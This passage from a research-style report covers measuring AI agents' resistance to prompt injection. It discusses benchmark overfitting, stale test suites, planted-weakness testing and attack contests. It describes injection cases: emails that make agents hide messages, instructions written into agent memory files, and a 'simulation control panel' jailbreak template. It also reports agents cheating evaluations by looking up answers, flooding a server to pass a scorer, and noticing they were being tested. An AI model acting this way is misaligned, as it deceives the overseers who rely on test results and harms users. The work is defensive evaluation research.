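1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as two percentage points.
2. A developer submits a version of the agent, and the organiser measures its ASR on the hidden cases.
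3. If this ASR is lower than the developer's best published score by more than the step size, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it.
4. Otherwise, the organiser publishes the old best score again.

The developer never learns whether a failed version was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse. Someone who submits random variations therefore can't pick out the ones that scored slightly higher by chance. With steps of two points, the published score can improve at most about 50 times, which greatly limits how many versions the developer could reach.

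In a variant with no fixed step size, the required improvement depends on how much the two versions' results differ. Suppose a new version fixes 25 of the 629 cases and breaks 15. Its ASR is 1.6 points lower, which exceeds the required improvement of about 1.0 point, so the organiser publishes the new score. If it fixes 22 and breaks 18, the improvement is only 0.6 points, so the developer sees the old score again.

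Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest through this variant. The resulting ranking was very close to the original, so withholding the small changes did little harm.

The Ladder's formal guarantee is weak for a suite as small as AgentDojo. For 1,000 versions and 629 independent cases, the theorem gives a margin of about 42 points even with the best step size. That is smaller than the 74 points for plain yes-or-no feedback, but reducing the margin to ten points would take about 43,000 cases. The Ladder did much better than its guarantee in Blum and Hardt's experiments, where it resisted the majority-vote trick.

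A developer with several accounts can also get around the limit on feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder can't protect a public suite, because developers can run the cases themselves and see every score.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' algorithm, Thresholdout, is designed for a developer who has some cases to work with and wants to check the results on hidden ones. The two sets have to come from the same source. For each version:

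1. The algorithm compares the version's score on the developer's cases with its score on the hidden cases.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, such as four points, the algorithm returns the developer's own score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the hidden score with a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
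4. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that a developer can't work out a hidden score by testing versions close to the threshold. When the two sets agree, the algorithm doesn't reveal the hidden score, and when they disagree, it reveals only an approximate one. Only versions that have overfitted to the developer's own cases count against the budget, so a careful developer can check very many versions.

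In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the analyst from overfitting to the held-out examples. In a second simulation, 20 of the measurements predicted the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

Dwork and colleagues used less noise in these simulations than their proof requires. Under the proof, guaranteeing a ten-point margin for 1,000 versions would take more than a million hidden cases, even with a budget of one. For today's agent suites, both algorithms are therefore better seen as sensible ways to limit feedback than as guarantees.

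### Is this a real problem?

Studies of real contests suggest that the worst case described by the theory seldom happens. On Kaggle, contestants see their scores on one part of the test during the contest, and a private part decides the winner. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests and found little overfitting, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Any effect on the top submissions' accuracy was typically below one percentage point. In the few contests with larger gaps, the test was usually very small or the organisers had not divided it randomly.

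For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used for almost a decade, by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, not that the models had overfitted to the old ones. Each point gained on the old tests came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of models hardly changed. If researchers had merely adapted their models to the old images, gains on the new tests should have been smaller than gains on the old ones.

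Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse does so little harm partly because researchers who ignore small changes in score and build only on clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder. The number of possible labels may also matter, since *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that tests with many labels, such as ImageNet, are harder to overfit. A filter that sorts text into attacks and harmless messages has only two labels, so it lacks this protection.

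These findings are good evidence that choosing versions by score need not ruin a large test. But Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum, about 16 times AgentDojo's 629. More importantly, an attacker designs cases to defeat a particular model, which nobody did for the private Kaggle cases or the new ImageNet photographs.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a way to write down the difference. They study predictions that change the data they are meant to predict, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto a quiet road. For an agent, let $D(\varphi)$ be the attacks people send when the old defence $\varphi$ is in place, and $D(\theta)$ the attacks they send against the new defence $\theta$. If $R(\theta, D)$ is the new defence's ASR on the attacks in $D$, then

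$$R(\theta, D(\theta)) = R(\theta, D(\varphi)) + \big[R(\theta, D(\theta)) - R(\theta, D(\varphi))\big]$$

The first term on the right is the ASR on the old attacks, and the bracket is the change caused by the attackers' response. A fixed suite measures only the first term, and the Ladder and Thresholdout can only make that measurement more accurate. For PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the bracket is roughly 28 points based on the results given earlier, far larger than the reuse effects Roelofs and colleagues found.

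Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe conditions under which repeated retraining stabilizes. One condition is that small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data. Attackers may not meet this condition, since a filter that blocks one more phrase might lead them to switch to a completely different strategy.

### What is known about agents

Some evidence suggests that agents can improve through repeated scoring without obvious overfitting. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites agents and keeps those that score well. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, the held-out score in one run rose from 69.1% for the starting agent to 86.3% for the final one. In each run examined, every later version scored higher on the held-out cases than those before it.

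This rules out the worst kind of overfitting, in which further tuning makes an agent worse on new cases. But the score used for selection could still have overstated performance on new cases, because it can rise faster than the held-out score even while both are rising.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why AI agents that do machine-learning research seldom overfit to a benchmark they use repeatedly. It proposes that if a short description is enough for a fresh agent to reproduce the final model, that model can't depend on many details of the test. The same agents did overfit when they had access to the validation data. Agent security may face a similar risk, because developers often have the full text of every attack.

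Neither experiment involved attacks, so they don't show how much reuse distorts an ASR. To measure that distortion, a tester could split a set of attacks randomly into two halves, keeping cases that share a task or goal together, then tune a defence on one half for many rounds and compare the ASRs on the two halves. This would show only the effect of reuse, and the tester would still need new attacks to find out how the defence performs against an opponent.

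### Collecting new tests from failures

A dynamic benchmark replaces a fixed test with one that grows as people find new failures. It seems an obvious remedy, but Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, show that progress can stall. Their model covers classifiers in general. For a filter that detects attacks, each round goes like this:

1. Developers build a filter that is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the current test.
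2. People collect texts that the filter gets wrong, drawn evenly from all its failures.
3. The organiser makes the next test from equal parts of the original test and each set of failures found so far.

At the end, all the filters vote on each text. If $\varepsilon$ is 5% and the original test is representative, the first filter is wrong on at most 5% of texts. Its failures make up half of the second test, so the second filter is wrong on at most 10% of those failures, and both filters are wrong on at most 0.5% of all texts. The same reasoning gives at most 0.75% for the first and third filters and 1.5% for the second and third. The majority is wrong only if at least two filters are, so adding these bounds shows that three rounds reduce the error from 5% to at most 2.75%. In general, the error falls from the order of $\varepsilon$ to the order of $\varepsilon^2$.

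More rounds may not improve on this, because each new set of failures makes the older ones a smaller part of the test. By the twentieth round, each set is 5% of the test, so a filter could fail on an entire old set that earlier filters handled correctly and still meet the 5% limit. Shirali and colleagues prove that, however long the process runs, the vote can still be wrong on at least $\varepsilon^2/8$ of texts, or about 0.03% here. The proof constructs a bad case, so it doesn't mean that every benchmark will stall. Later rounds could also still help within the large gap between 0.03% and 2.75%.

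To see whether stalling happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only examples that a base model had classified correctly, so an error of zero was possible. The error levelled off above zero in the simulations, and on CIFAR-10, runs that were doing badly tended to stay that way.

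Ambiguous cases make the problem worse. If the share of texts with random labels exceeds $\varepsilon$, every filter will fail on many of them, and they will come to make up a substantial part of the test. In an agent suite, this could happen with broken cases or with instructions that people can't agree are attacks.

Shirali and colleagues also propose a hierarchical design that runs the three-round process three times. Each new run starts from a test that includes the failures of the earlier runs' combined filters, and the three combined filters then vote. This reduces the error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$, but it requires nine sequential rounds of collection, and the final defence has to run nine filters on every text. A third level would require 27 rounds, and Shirali and colleagues knew of no real dynamic benchmark that had run for more than 20.

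Several of the theory's assumptions fail for attacks on agents. The theory assumes a fixed population of texts, but attackers write new ones in response to each defence. It assumes that people can sample evenly from all of a filter's failures, but a real search may return many versions of the same attack, as RLHammer's did. It also assumes that a perfect filter exists, although the same sentence can be a legitimate instruction in one task and an attack in another.

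Shirali and colleagues also measure success differently, by average error, which makes sense when mistakes occur at random. But an attacker who finds one of the 0.03% of texts that still get through can send it to every customer's agent.

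## How to tell a solved test suite from a stale one

In 2024, AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded against GPT-4o in nearly half of all cases. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) reports attack success rates of no more than 1% on the same suite for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and equally low rates on AgentDyn. But on RedClaw-Bench, the paper's own benchmark, attacks succeeded 64.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 62.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

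Li and colleagues conclude that the older suites are outdated, but the models may also have solved them. A suite is solved if agents would do as well on new cases of the same kind as on its own. It is stale if its scores no longer predict how agents would handle current faults and attacks. A suite can be both if agents have learned to resist one kind of attack and attackers have moved on to another.

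### What the AutoRedClaw figures allow

Unlike AgentDojo, RedClaw-Bench tests "Claw-style" agents, named after the personal assistant OpenClaw. These agents keep their instructions, memories and reusable skills in files and reload them in later sessions. In an "inject" case, an email or web page contains text meant to make the agent write a malicious instruction into one of these files. A "trigger" case starts with the malicious instruction already in the file and tests whether the agent acts on it. The rates of 64.7% and 62.0% are for inject cases. AgentDojo has no cases of either kind, so a model could do well on AgentDojo and badly on RedClaw-Bench, and both results could be correct.

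Li and colleagues also built RedClaw-Bench from successful attacks. They had DeepSeek V4 Pro write candidate cases and kept those in which the attack worked on an OpenClaw agent based on the same model. After 1,500 candidates, 20.1% of inject cases and 46.1% of trigger cases had passed. Discarding failed attacks raises the ASR for any model that shares DeepSeek's weaknesses. The most pessimistic correction assumes that GPT-5.4 would have resisted every discarded inject case. This lowers its ASR on inject cases from 64.7% to about 13% (0.201 × 64.7%), still far above 1%.

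The benchmark also includes 30 ordinary prompt injections, which try to hijack the agent within one session, as AgentDojo's do. Li and colleagues ran these on two coding agents:

| Agent | Ordinary injections | Inject cases |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | 39 of 60 (65.0%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 16 of 60 (26.7%) |

Codex was almost three times as vulnerable when the attack targeted its stored files, so the type of attack probably explains much of the gap between GPT-5.4's results on the two benchmarks. For Claude Code, the difference could be due to chance.

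Both agents did worse on the ordinary injections than the same models did on AgentDojo, but the evidence is weak. With 30 cases, the 95% confidence intervals for the attack success rate run from about 12% to 41% for Codex and 7% to 34% for Claude Code. If the filter also kept only a fifth of these cases, Codex's rate before filtering could have been as low as 5%.

The figures therefore show that AgentDojo misses a serious risk to claw-style agents. They don't show whether GPT-5.4 resists ordinary injections in general or only the ones in AgentDojo. To find out, a tester could keep AgentDojo's tasks and search for new attacks, as Ma and colleagues did with other models. Claude Haiku 4.5's ASR was below 2% in their search. We would expect an ASR this low if the model had solved the suite, at least against attackers no stronger than that search.

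### Six causes of staleness

A near-perfect score can have several causes, and each leaves a different sign:

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Nearly all agents score at the limit, and the differences between them are within chance |
| Leakage into training | A model can reproduce hidden marker text from the suite, or does much worse on new cases of the same kind |
| Answers found during the test | Transcripts show the agent looking up the suite or its solutions |
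| Attacks that have moved on | Recent attacks work on agents that resist the suite's attacks |
| Changed tools and permissions | Agents in use can read, change or run things that the suite leaves out |
| Broken scoring | Two scorers disagree about the same run, or the score contradicts the transcript |

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can expect. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit, the benchmark has only stagnated. If the benchmark is a valid test, saturation means that models have mastered the task.

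To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$, on a test of $n$ cases:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

An $S$ close to 1 means the gap is small compared with the expected noise. If the best agent resists 99.5% of AgentDojo's 629 attacked cases and the fifth best resists 98%, $S$ is 0.79, which Akhtar and colleagues classify as high saturation.

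The usual formula for the noise divides by $n$. Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ to stop very large tests from dominating the results. With $n$, the same two scores give an $S$ of 0.003, which is very low saturation. For AgentDojo, $\sqrt{n}$ may be more realistic, since it is about 25, close to the 27 attacker goals that the 629 cases share. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on the formula. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to $n$, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking changed little.

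SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real past bugs in open-source software. Akhtar and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI found that scores on the benchmark increasingly reflect whether a model saw the relevant code in training. OpenAI also found that many of the tasks models often failed had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A benchmark can therefore go stale in two ways at once, with leaked code raising scores and faulty tests lowering them.

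*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting canaries, which are unique random strings that a model could know only if it had seen the data. If a model reproduces a canary, it has almost certainly seen the file containing it, but its score may not have benefited. A model may also have learned from a copy of the tasks without the canary, which this test would miss. Comparing a model's scores on old and new cases directly measures the effect of this exposure on the score, if the new cases are equally hard.

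**Answers found during the test.** An agent with internet access can look up a solution even if the benchmark is too new to have been in the model's training data. In November 2025, CAISI published an analysis of its past evaluations. It used a language model to search the transcripts for cheating, and people checked the successful cases the model found.

Cybench is a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string. GPT-5 found the string or a published walkthrough online in three runs, and o3 did so in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI had also accidentally left one Cybench solution in a configuration file in the test environment, and agents found it.

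Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, found successful lookups in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some. These lookups hardly affected CAISI's averages, but the models tested are now old, and on Cybench only the more capable ones succeeded at lookups. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that agents later went further on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, where they realised they were being tested and searched for the benchmark's specification.

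A test suite can be stale because attacks have changed since it was built. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to collections of network traffic from the 1990s that were obsolete within two years, but that researchers kept using to test intrusion detectors for more than a decade. The clearest example for agents is CAISI's earlier test, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted most of the existing attacks but few of the new ones.

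A test suite can go stale when agents gain tools or permissions it doesn't cover. AgentDojo gives its agents a fixed set of purpose-built tools, while Claw-style agents mostly work through a command line and a web browser, and can install new skills. Li and colleagues cite malicious skills on a public site, ClawHub, that disguised password theft as a routine setup step. Improving AgentDojo's attack texts wouldn't test for this, because its agents can't install anything. A tester can find such a gap without running any tests, by listing everything the agent can read, change or run and crossing off what the suite covers.

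**Broken scoring.** In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a particular software vulnerability to produce a specified effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. CAISI found that GPT-4o had instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The scorer checked only the effect, so the agent passed. Such tricks accounted for at least 4.8% of CAISI's logs on its internal version of the benchmark, far more than the lookups did. Scoring can be wrong from the start, but it can also become less reliable over time because more capable agents find more ways around it.

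The scorer can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to fool it. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) kept the attacks and the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scorer. The scorers' results differed in 22 of 25 attack categories, and one keyword-matching scorer counted a refusal as a successful attack. The number of categories doesn't show how large the differences were, so a tester still has to calculate the attack success rate under each scorer.

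### The pesticide paradox

A suite can also lose its value without any leak, cheating or mistake. Software testers call this the pesticide paradox. Boris Beizer's *Software Testing Techniques* (second edition, 1990) states as a law that every method of preventing or finding bugs leaves "a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't deal with. The name comes from farming, where spraying a pesticide leaves the insects that resist it.

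Suppose that an agent has 100 weaknesses and a fixed suite can detect 60 of them. Before each release, the developer fixes half of the weaknesses that the suite still detects:

| Release | Weaknesses the suite can detect | Weaknesses it can't detect | Share it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| First | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Second | 15 | 40 | 27% |
| After many more | 0 | 40 | 0% |

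The agent does get safer, and the developer may have made every fix in good faith, but it ends up with a perfect score on the suite while 40 weaknesses remain. Unlike overfitting, this can happen even if every fix is completely general. The suite is still useful for checking that old weaknesses haven't come back, but its score doesn't measure the other 40.

### Testing the suite with planted weaknesses

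A tester can find out what a suite detects by running it on an agent with a known weakness. AgentDojo has passed a simple version of this test, since its stock attack often worked on GPT-4o. The near-zero attack success rates for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are therefore unlikely to mean that the suite can't detect weaknesses at all. But the GPT-4o result shows only that AgentDojo detects the weaknesses GPT-4o had.

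Mutation testing, a long-established method for ordinary software, makes this check systematic. As *Test vs Mutant* (2026) describes it, the tester makes many copies of a program, puts one artificial fault in each, and runs the test suite on all of them. Each faulty copy is called a mutant, and the suite "kills" it if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

A tester can change more than an agent's code. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines mutations of an agent's prompt, tools, model and context, changing one at a time. A good suite's results should change when an instruction is deleted, but not after a change that should make no difference, such as replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym.

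To test an attack suite this way on the airline agent from earlier:

1. The tester starts with an agent that the suite rates as safe.
2. The tester weakens it in one way, for example by removing the rule that stops text in a remarks field from deciding who receives a travel certificate.
3. The tester attacks the weakened agent directly to confirm that the weakness is real.
4. The tester runs the suite several times on both versions.
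5. If the ASR rises by more than chance would explain, the suite has detected the weakness.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, ran a large experiment of this kind, though with ordinary tests instead of attacks. One of their ten systems is an airline service in which one agent receives requests and passes them either to an agent that answers questions or to one that changes seats. A typical mutant gives the question-answering agent permission to change seats. Customers would still get correct answers, so a test that checked only the answers would miss the fault.

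Kahani and Bagherzadeh tested 1,084 mutants in 29,601 runs, with GPT-4.1 mini as the model. They ran each test three times and counted a mutant as killed if at least two runs differed from the original system's usual behaviour. They compared three simple suites that imitate common practice:

| Suite | Mutants killed by any change in tool use or handoffs | Mutants killed by a forbidden tool call |
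|---|---|---|
| Quick checks of the agents nearest the entry point | 71.7% | 55.9% |
| One or two tests per agent | 56.0% | 50.3% |
| A random tenth of all possible tests | 48.8% | 40.1% |

Even the best of these suites missed 44% of the mutants that could lead to a forbidden tool call. A reference suite with a test for every agent, tool, permission and handoff detected 100%, because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only mutants that its tests could detect. The experiment therefore can't show what the reference suite misses.

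They highlight the removal of a restriction as the hardest fault to detect. The three suites caught only 19% to 28% of these mutants. This is less alarming than it seems because, in their set-up, removing a restriction did not give the agent permission to use the tool, so these mutants could not make a forbidden call. When a mutation did grant permission, the suites caught 49% to 62% of the mutants.

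Researchers have also used planted flaws to grade the people and programs that look for them. *AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models trained to have hidden behaviours and, in many cases, not to admit to them. An AI investigator tries to find each behaviour using different sets of tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone did not help the investigator. A developer choosing an evaluation method should therefore test the whole procedure on planted flaws, not just its parts.

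The alternative is to grade testers on real applications. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten open-source agent applications and 46 attack scenarios, each with its own check of whether the attack succeeded. In one case study, the testing tool Promptfoo sent ten messages to a coding agent to try to make it reveal a password-like key, and failed. In another, it got a confidential memo from an office assistant with its fifth message, after claiming that a project lead had approved the request.

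Promptfoo may have failed against the coding agent because the agent is robust or because Promptfoo is a weak attacker. Its success in the office application shows that it can break some agents, but that application differed in its tools, rules and language model. Planting a weakness in the coding agent would give a clearer answer. If Promptfoo could not find that weakness either, its failure on the original agent would be little evidence of robustness.

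### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Planted weaknesses can also be used to estimate how many real ones a suite has missed, a method called error seeding. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it for ordinary software in 1972, according to QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part I*.

Suppose that a tester plants 20 weaknesses in an agent. The suite finds 12 of them, along with 30 native weaknesses, which were there already. It has found 60% of the planted weaknesses. If it has also found 60% of the native ones, their total number is

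$$\hat N = \frac{\text{native weaknesses found}}{\text{share of planted weaknesses found}} = \frac{30}{12/20} = 50$$

About 20 native weaknesses would then remain undiscovered.

The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. If the suite finds each weakness independently with the same probability, a rough 95% interval for the total is 33 to 76, so between 3 and 46 native weaknesses could remain. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981) derived proper confidence limits for the method, which earlier users had often applied without them.

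Planting more weaknesses narrows the interval, but it doesn't help if planted weaknesses are easier to find than native ones. Let $p_{\text{planted}}$ and $p_{\text{native}}$ be the chances that the suite finds a weakness of each kind, and let $N$ be the true number of native weaknesses. On average, the estimate is then approximately

$$\hat N \approx N \times \frac{p_{\text{native}}}{p_{\text{planted}}}$$

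If a suite finds 12 of 20 planted weaknesses and 30 native ones, a tester who assumes the same 60% detection rate for both will estimate that there are 50 native weaknesses, with 20 still to be found. But if the suite finds only 30% of native weaknesses, there are 100, and 70 remain. The tester can't detect this mistake from the results, because the suite finds the same number of planted and native weaknesses in both cases.

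Testers usually plant weaknesses they already know about, and those are the kinds a suite is most likely to cover. The pesticide paradox makes this problem worse. Suppose the suite finds 60% of familiar weaknesses and no others. If the agent has 50 familiar weaknesses, the total estimated from the planted ones will be about 50, whether the agent has ten unfamiliar weaknesses or a thousand.

In AuditBench, the way a flaw was planted affected how easy it was to find. The investigator had more success with models that had learned their hidden behaviour from artificial documents than with models that had learned it from demonstrations. More training against confessing made the behaviour even harder to find. An error-seeding estimate based on the document-trained models would therefore differ from one based on the demonstration-trained models, even for the same investigator.

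The bias can also go the other way. In Xu and Gao's comparison, a simple classifier did better on injected errors, but GPT-4.1 did slightly better on natural ones. The errors were mistakes in transcripts, not security weaknesses, but the results show that a correction calculated for one tester may be wrong for another.

Testers can avoid using artificial weaknesses by comparing two independent searches for real ones. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, outside testers found 20 bugs, including 4 of the 20 already known. They found 20% of the known bugs, so the estimated total is 20/0.20 = 100. This assumes that unknown bugs are not "fundamentally different" from known ones. If some bugs are easy for everyone to find, both groups will tend to find them, and the larger overlap will again make the estimate too low. Two teams that attack an agent with similar methods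 would have the same problem.

Counting weaknesses is also harder in agents than in ordinary programs. Ten differently worded emails that make an agent pay a stranger may exploit one weakness or several, and the estimated total depends on how the tester counts them. A tester could instead count each pairing of a place where an attacker can write with a harmful action the agent can take, such as a remarks field with issuing a travel certificate. The share of planted weaknesses found for each pairing is more useful than an estimated total, because the developer can see from a zero which kind of weakness the suite can't detect.

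## Ways to renew a test suite and keep its scores comparable

A stale test suite needs new cases. People can write them in public contests, and software can generate them or search for them. But new cases are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones, so the tester also needs a way to tell whether a lower score comes from a weaker agent or a harder test.

### A public competition

Gray Swan, a company that organises attack contests, ran the public contest mentioned earlier, which tested 13 leading models. It designed the scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

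The contest had 41 scenarios. Of these, 18 involved agents that use tools such as email or shopping services, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the same inbox. The attacker has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and omit that email from the summary.

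Contestants saw the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to cause. They wrote the planted text, watched the agent respond, and could try again. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action without giving the user any sign of it. Code checked the action, and a language model judged the agent's reply. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that contestants could not pick targets by reputation.

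After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how vulnerable the models were to a persistent attacker. Contestants found at least one working attack on Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

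Successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants had not run out of attacks when the contest ended. But many of the successes were variations on one idea. A single contestant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. Together they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a contest's results can depend heavily on who takes part.

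Conditions also differed from ordinary use. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off their separate safety filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Contestants knew more about the agent's situation than most real attackers would, but they could not continue an attack over several conversation turns.

### Attacks that transfer in one direction

Dziemian and colleagues then selected 2,679 successful attacks, with up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and ran them on every model. Attacks that had worked on robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, but not the other way round:

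| Model the attacks had first beaten | Success against Claude Opus 4.5 | Success against other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only strong attacks beat robust models. The data don't distinguish between these explanations, and only 44 of the attacks came from Opus.

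A new edition of a test suite would be saturated for Claude Opus 4.5 from the first day if it were built from attacks on Qwen3 VL. Attacks that beat the most robust model are much harder to collect, but they can reveal weaknesses in all the others.

Dziemian and colleagues intend to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. Dziemian (2026) announced this plan in March in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, so a second edition would have been due by about June. Gray Swan's *Latest News* page has posts up to August 2026, but none with results from a second edition. Gray Swan may have held one without posting the results there, but there is no public evidence yet that it can keep to a quarterly schedule.

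### Sharing attacks or keeping them private

Gray Swan divides the contest data among three groups:

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The scenarios and scoring software, and 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B that worked on no closed model |
| AI developers that took part | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | All the data |

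Gray Swan also offers to run the full set of attacks on other models. CAISI plans to use its copy to improve its own security tests.

This arrangement is a compromise. A developer has to know about a weakness to fix it, but an attack is no longer a fair test of an agent that has been trained on it. Under Gray Swan's rules, OpenAI can train on the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5, but it doesn't see the attacks that succeeded against Claude, so those can still be used to test OpenAI's next model.

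The same template may appear in both sets, which weakens the separation between them. A developer that trains on the simulation attack from its own data has in effect seen the copies that succeeded against its rivals' models. A tester should therefore remove close matches from the private portion before using it. Dziemian and colleagues found the template by measuring how similar the attack texts were, and the same method could identify these matches.

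Private attacks can also leak during testing. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the attacks there, so the developer has to promise not to save them for training. Even if the attacks stay secret, a developer who repeatedly receives scores on them can still overfit to them.

*LLMail-Inject* (2025) took the opposite approach and released all 208,095 attacks from a similar contest. Any researcher, including those with no connection to a large AI company, can now study the attacks or use them to train a defence. A model released since then may have been trained on them, so a low ASR on these attacks is weak evidence that it would resist new ones.

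A tester could combine the two approaches by keeping each edition's attacks private while it is in use and publishing them when the next edition replaces it. Developers would then have to wait to see most of the attacks, so the tester should report the most dangerous ones to them immediately and drop those from the test.

### Generated tests

Software can produce new cases much faster than a contest can. AutoDojo, for example, can generate new attack texts for existing tasks. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, built a generator for agents that search the web, which may come across pages with false or hostile content. It works like this:

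1. A language model invents a harmless question, a harmful answer, and a plan for an unreliable web page that could lead an agent from one to the other.
2. The software tries the case on a baseline agent. It keeps the case only if the agent gives the harmful answer with the page present and doesn't give it otherwise.
3. When the test takes place, another language model writes the page from the plan, using the current date.
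4. The software adds the page to a list of real search results, and a language model checks the tested agent's answer against a checklist.

Dong and colleagues generated 300 cases, divided equally among five risks, including prompt injection and misinformation. An agent based on GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful answer in 90.5% of runs when it received the results of a single search. The rate was 57.4% when the same model ran in a research program that could search several times.

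The simplest way to renew these cases is to repeat the third step with a later date. Dong and colleagues found that doing so reduced the attack success rate only slightly. A new date stops the page from looking old, but the question and the plan behind the page stay the same. An agent that had learned to recognise the plan would also pass the renewed case, so this method does little against overfitting.

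Changing the baseline agent in the second step has a larger effect. When Dong and colleagues replaced their original baseline, the small model Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5-mini, the surviving cases had consistently higher ASRs on the agents they tested. A tester can therefore make the suite harder as agents improve. However, the suite will contain only attacks that work on the baseline agent, so it will miss any weakness that agent doesn't have.

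*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's task and the scoring rules fixed and changes what the agent finds while it works. In the airline example, the customer would still want a Tuesday flight, and giving a certificate to a stranger would still count as a failure. But between rounds, the attacker could edit the files the agent reads, its tool descriptions, or the notes it saved from earlier tasks. The attacker sees the score after each round and uses it to choose the next changes.

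OpenART has 10,513 scenarios, which need a median of 97 tool calls, compared with two in AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues tested five models in 15 agent programs and measured an overall attack success rate of 85.0%, ranging from 59.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 94.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the attacker had the same budget but could change only the agent's instructions, the rate for DeepSeek fell to 81.6%. Changing the whole environment gave the attacker an advantage of about 2 percentage points in the simplest scenarios and 17 in the most complex.

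These high rates come from a search that keeps the best result of several rounds, so they don't show how often an ordinary change in the environment would cause harm. The search also produces a different environment for each agent, so two agents' scores are comparable only in that both agents faced the same attacker with the same budget.

The tester must also make sure that the agent can still complete the task safely in each changed environment. A human audit found that 99.3% of a sample of OpenART's scoring programs were correct, but a task that can't be completed safely is unfair even if its scoring program is correct.

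### Improving attacker and defender in turn

A developer can also renew the attacks continuously by training an attacker against the current agent, training the agent on the attacks that succeed, and repeating. However, the attacker and agent may cycle through the same strategies instead of improving.

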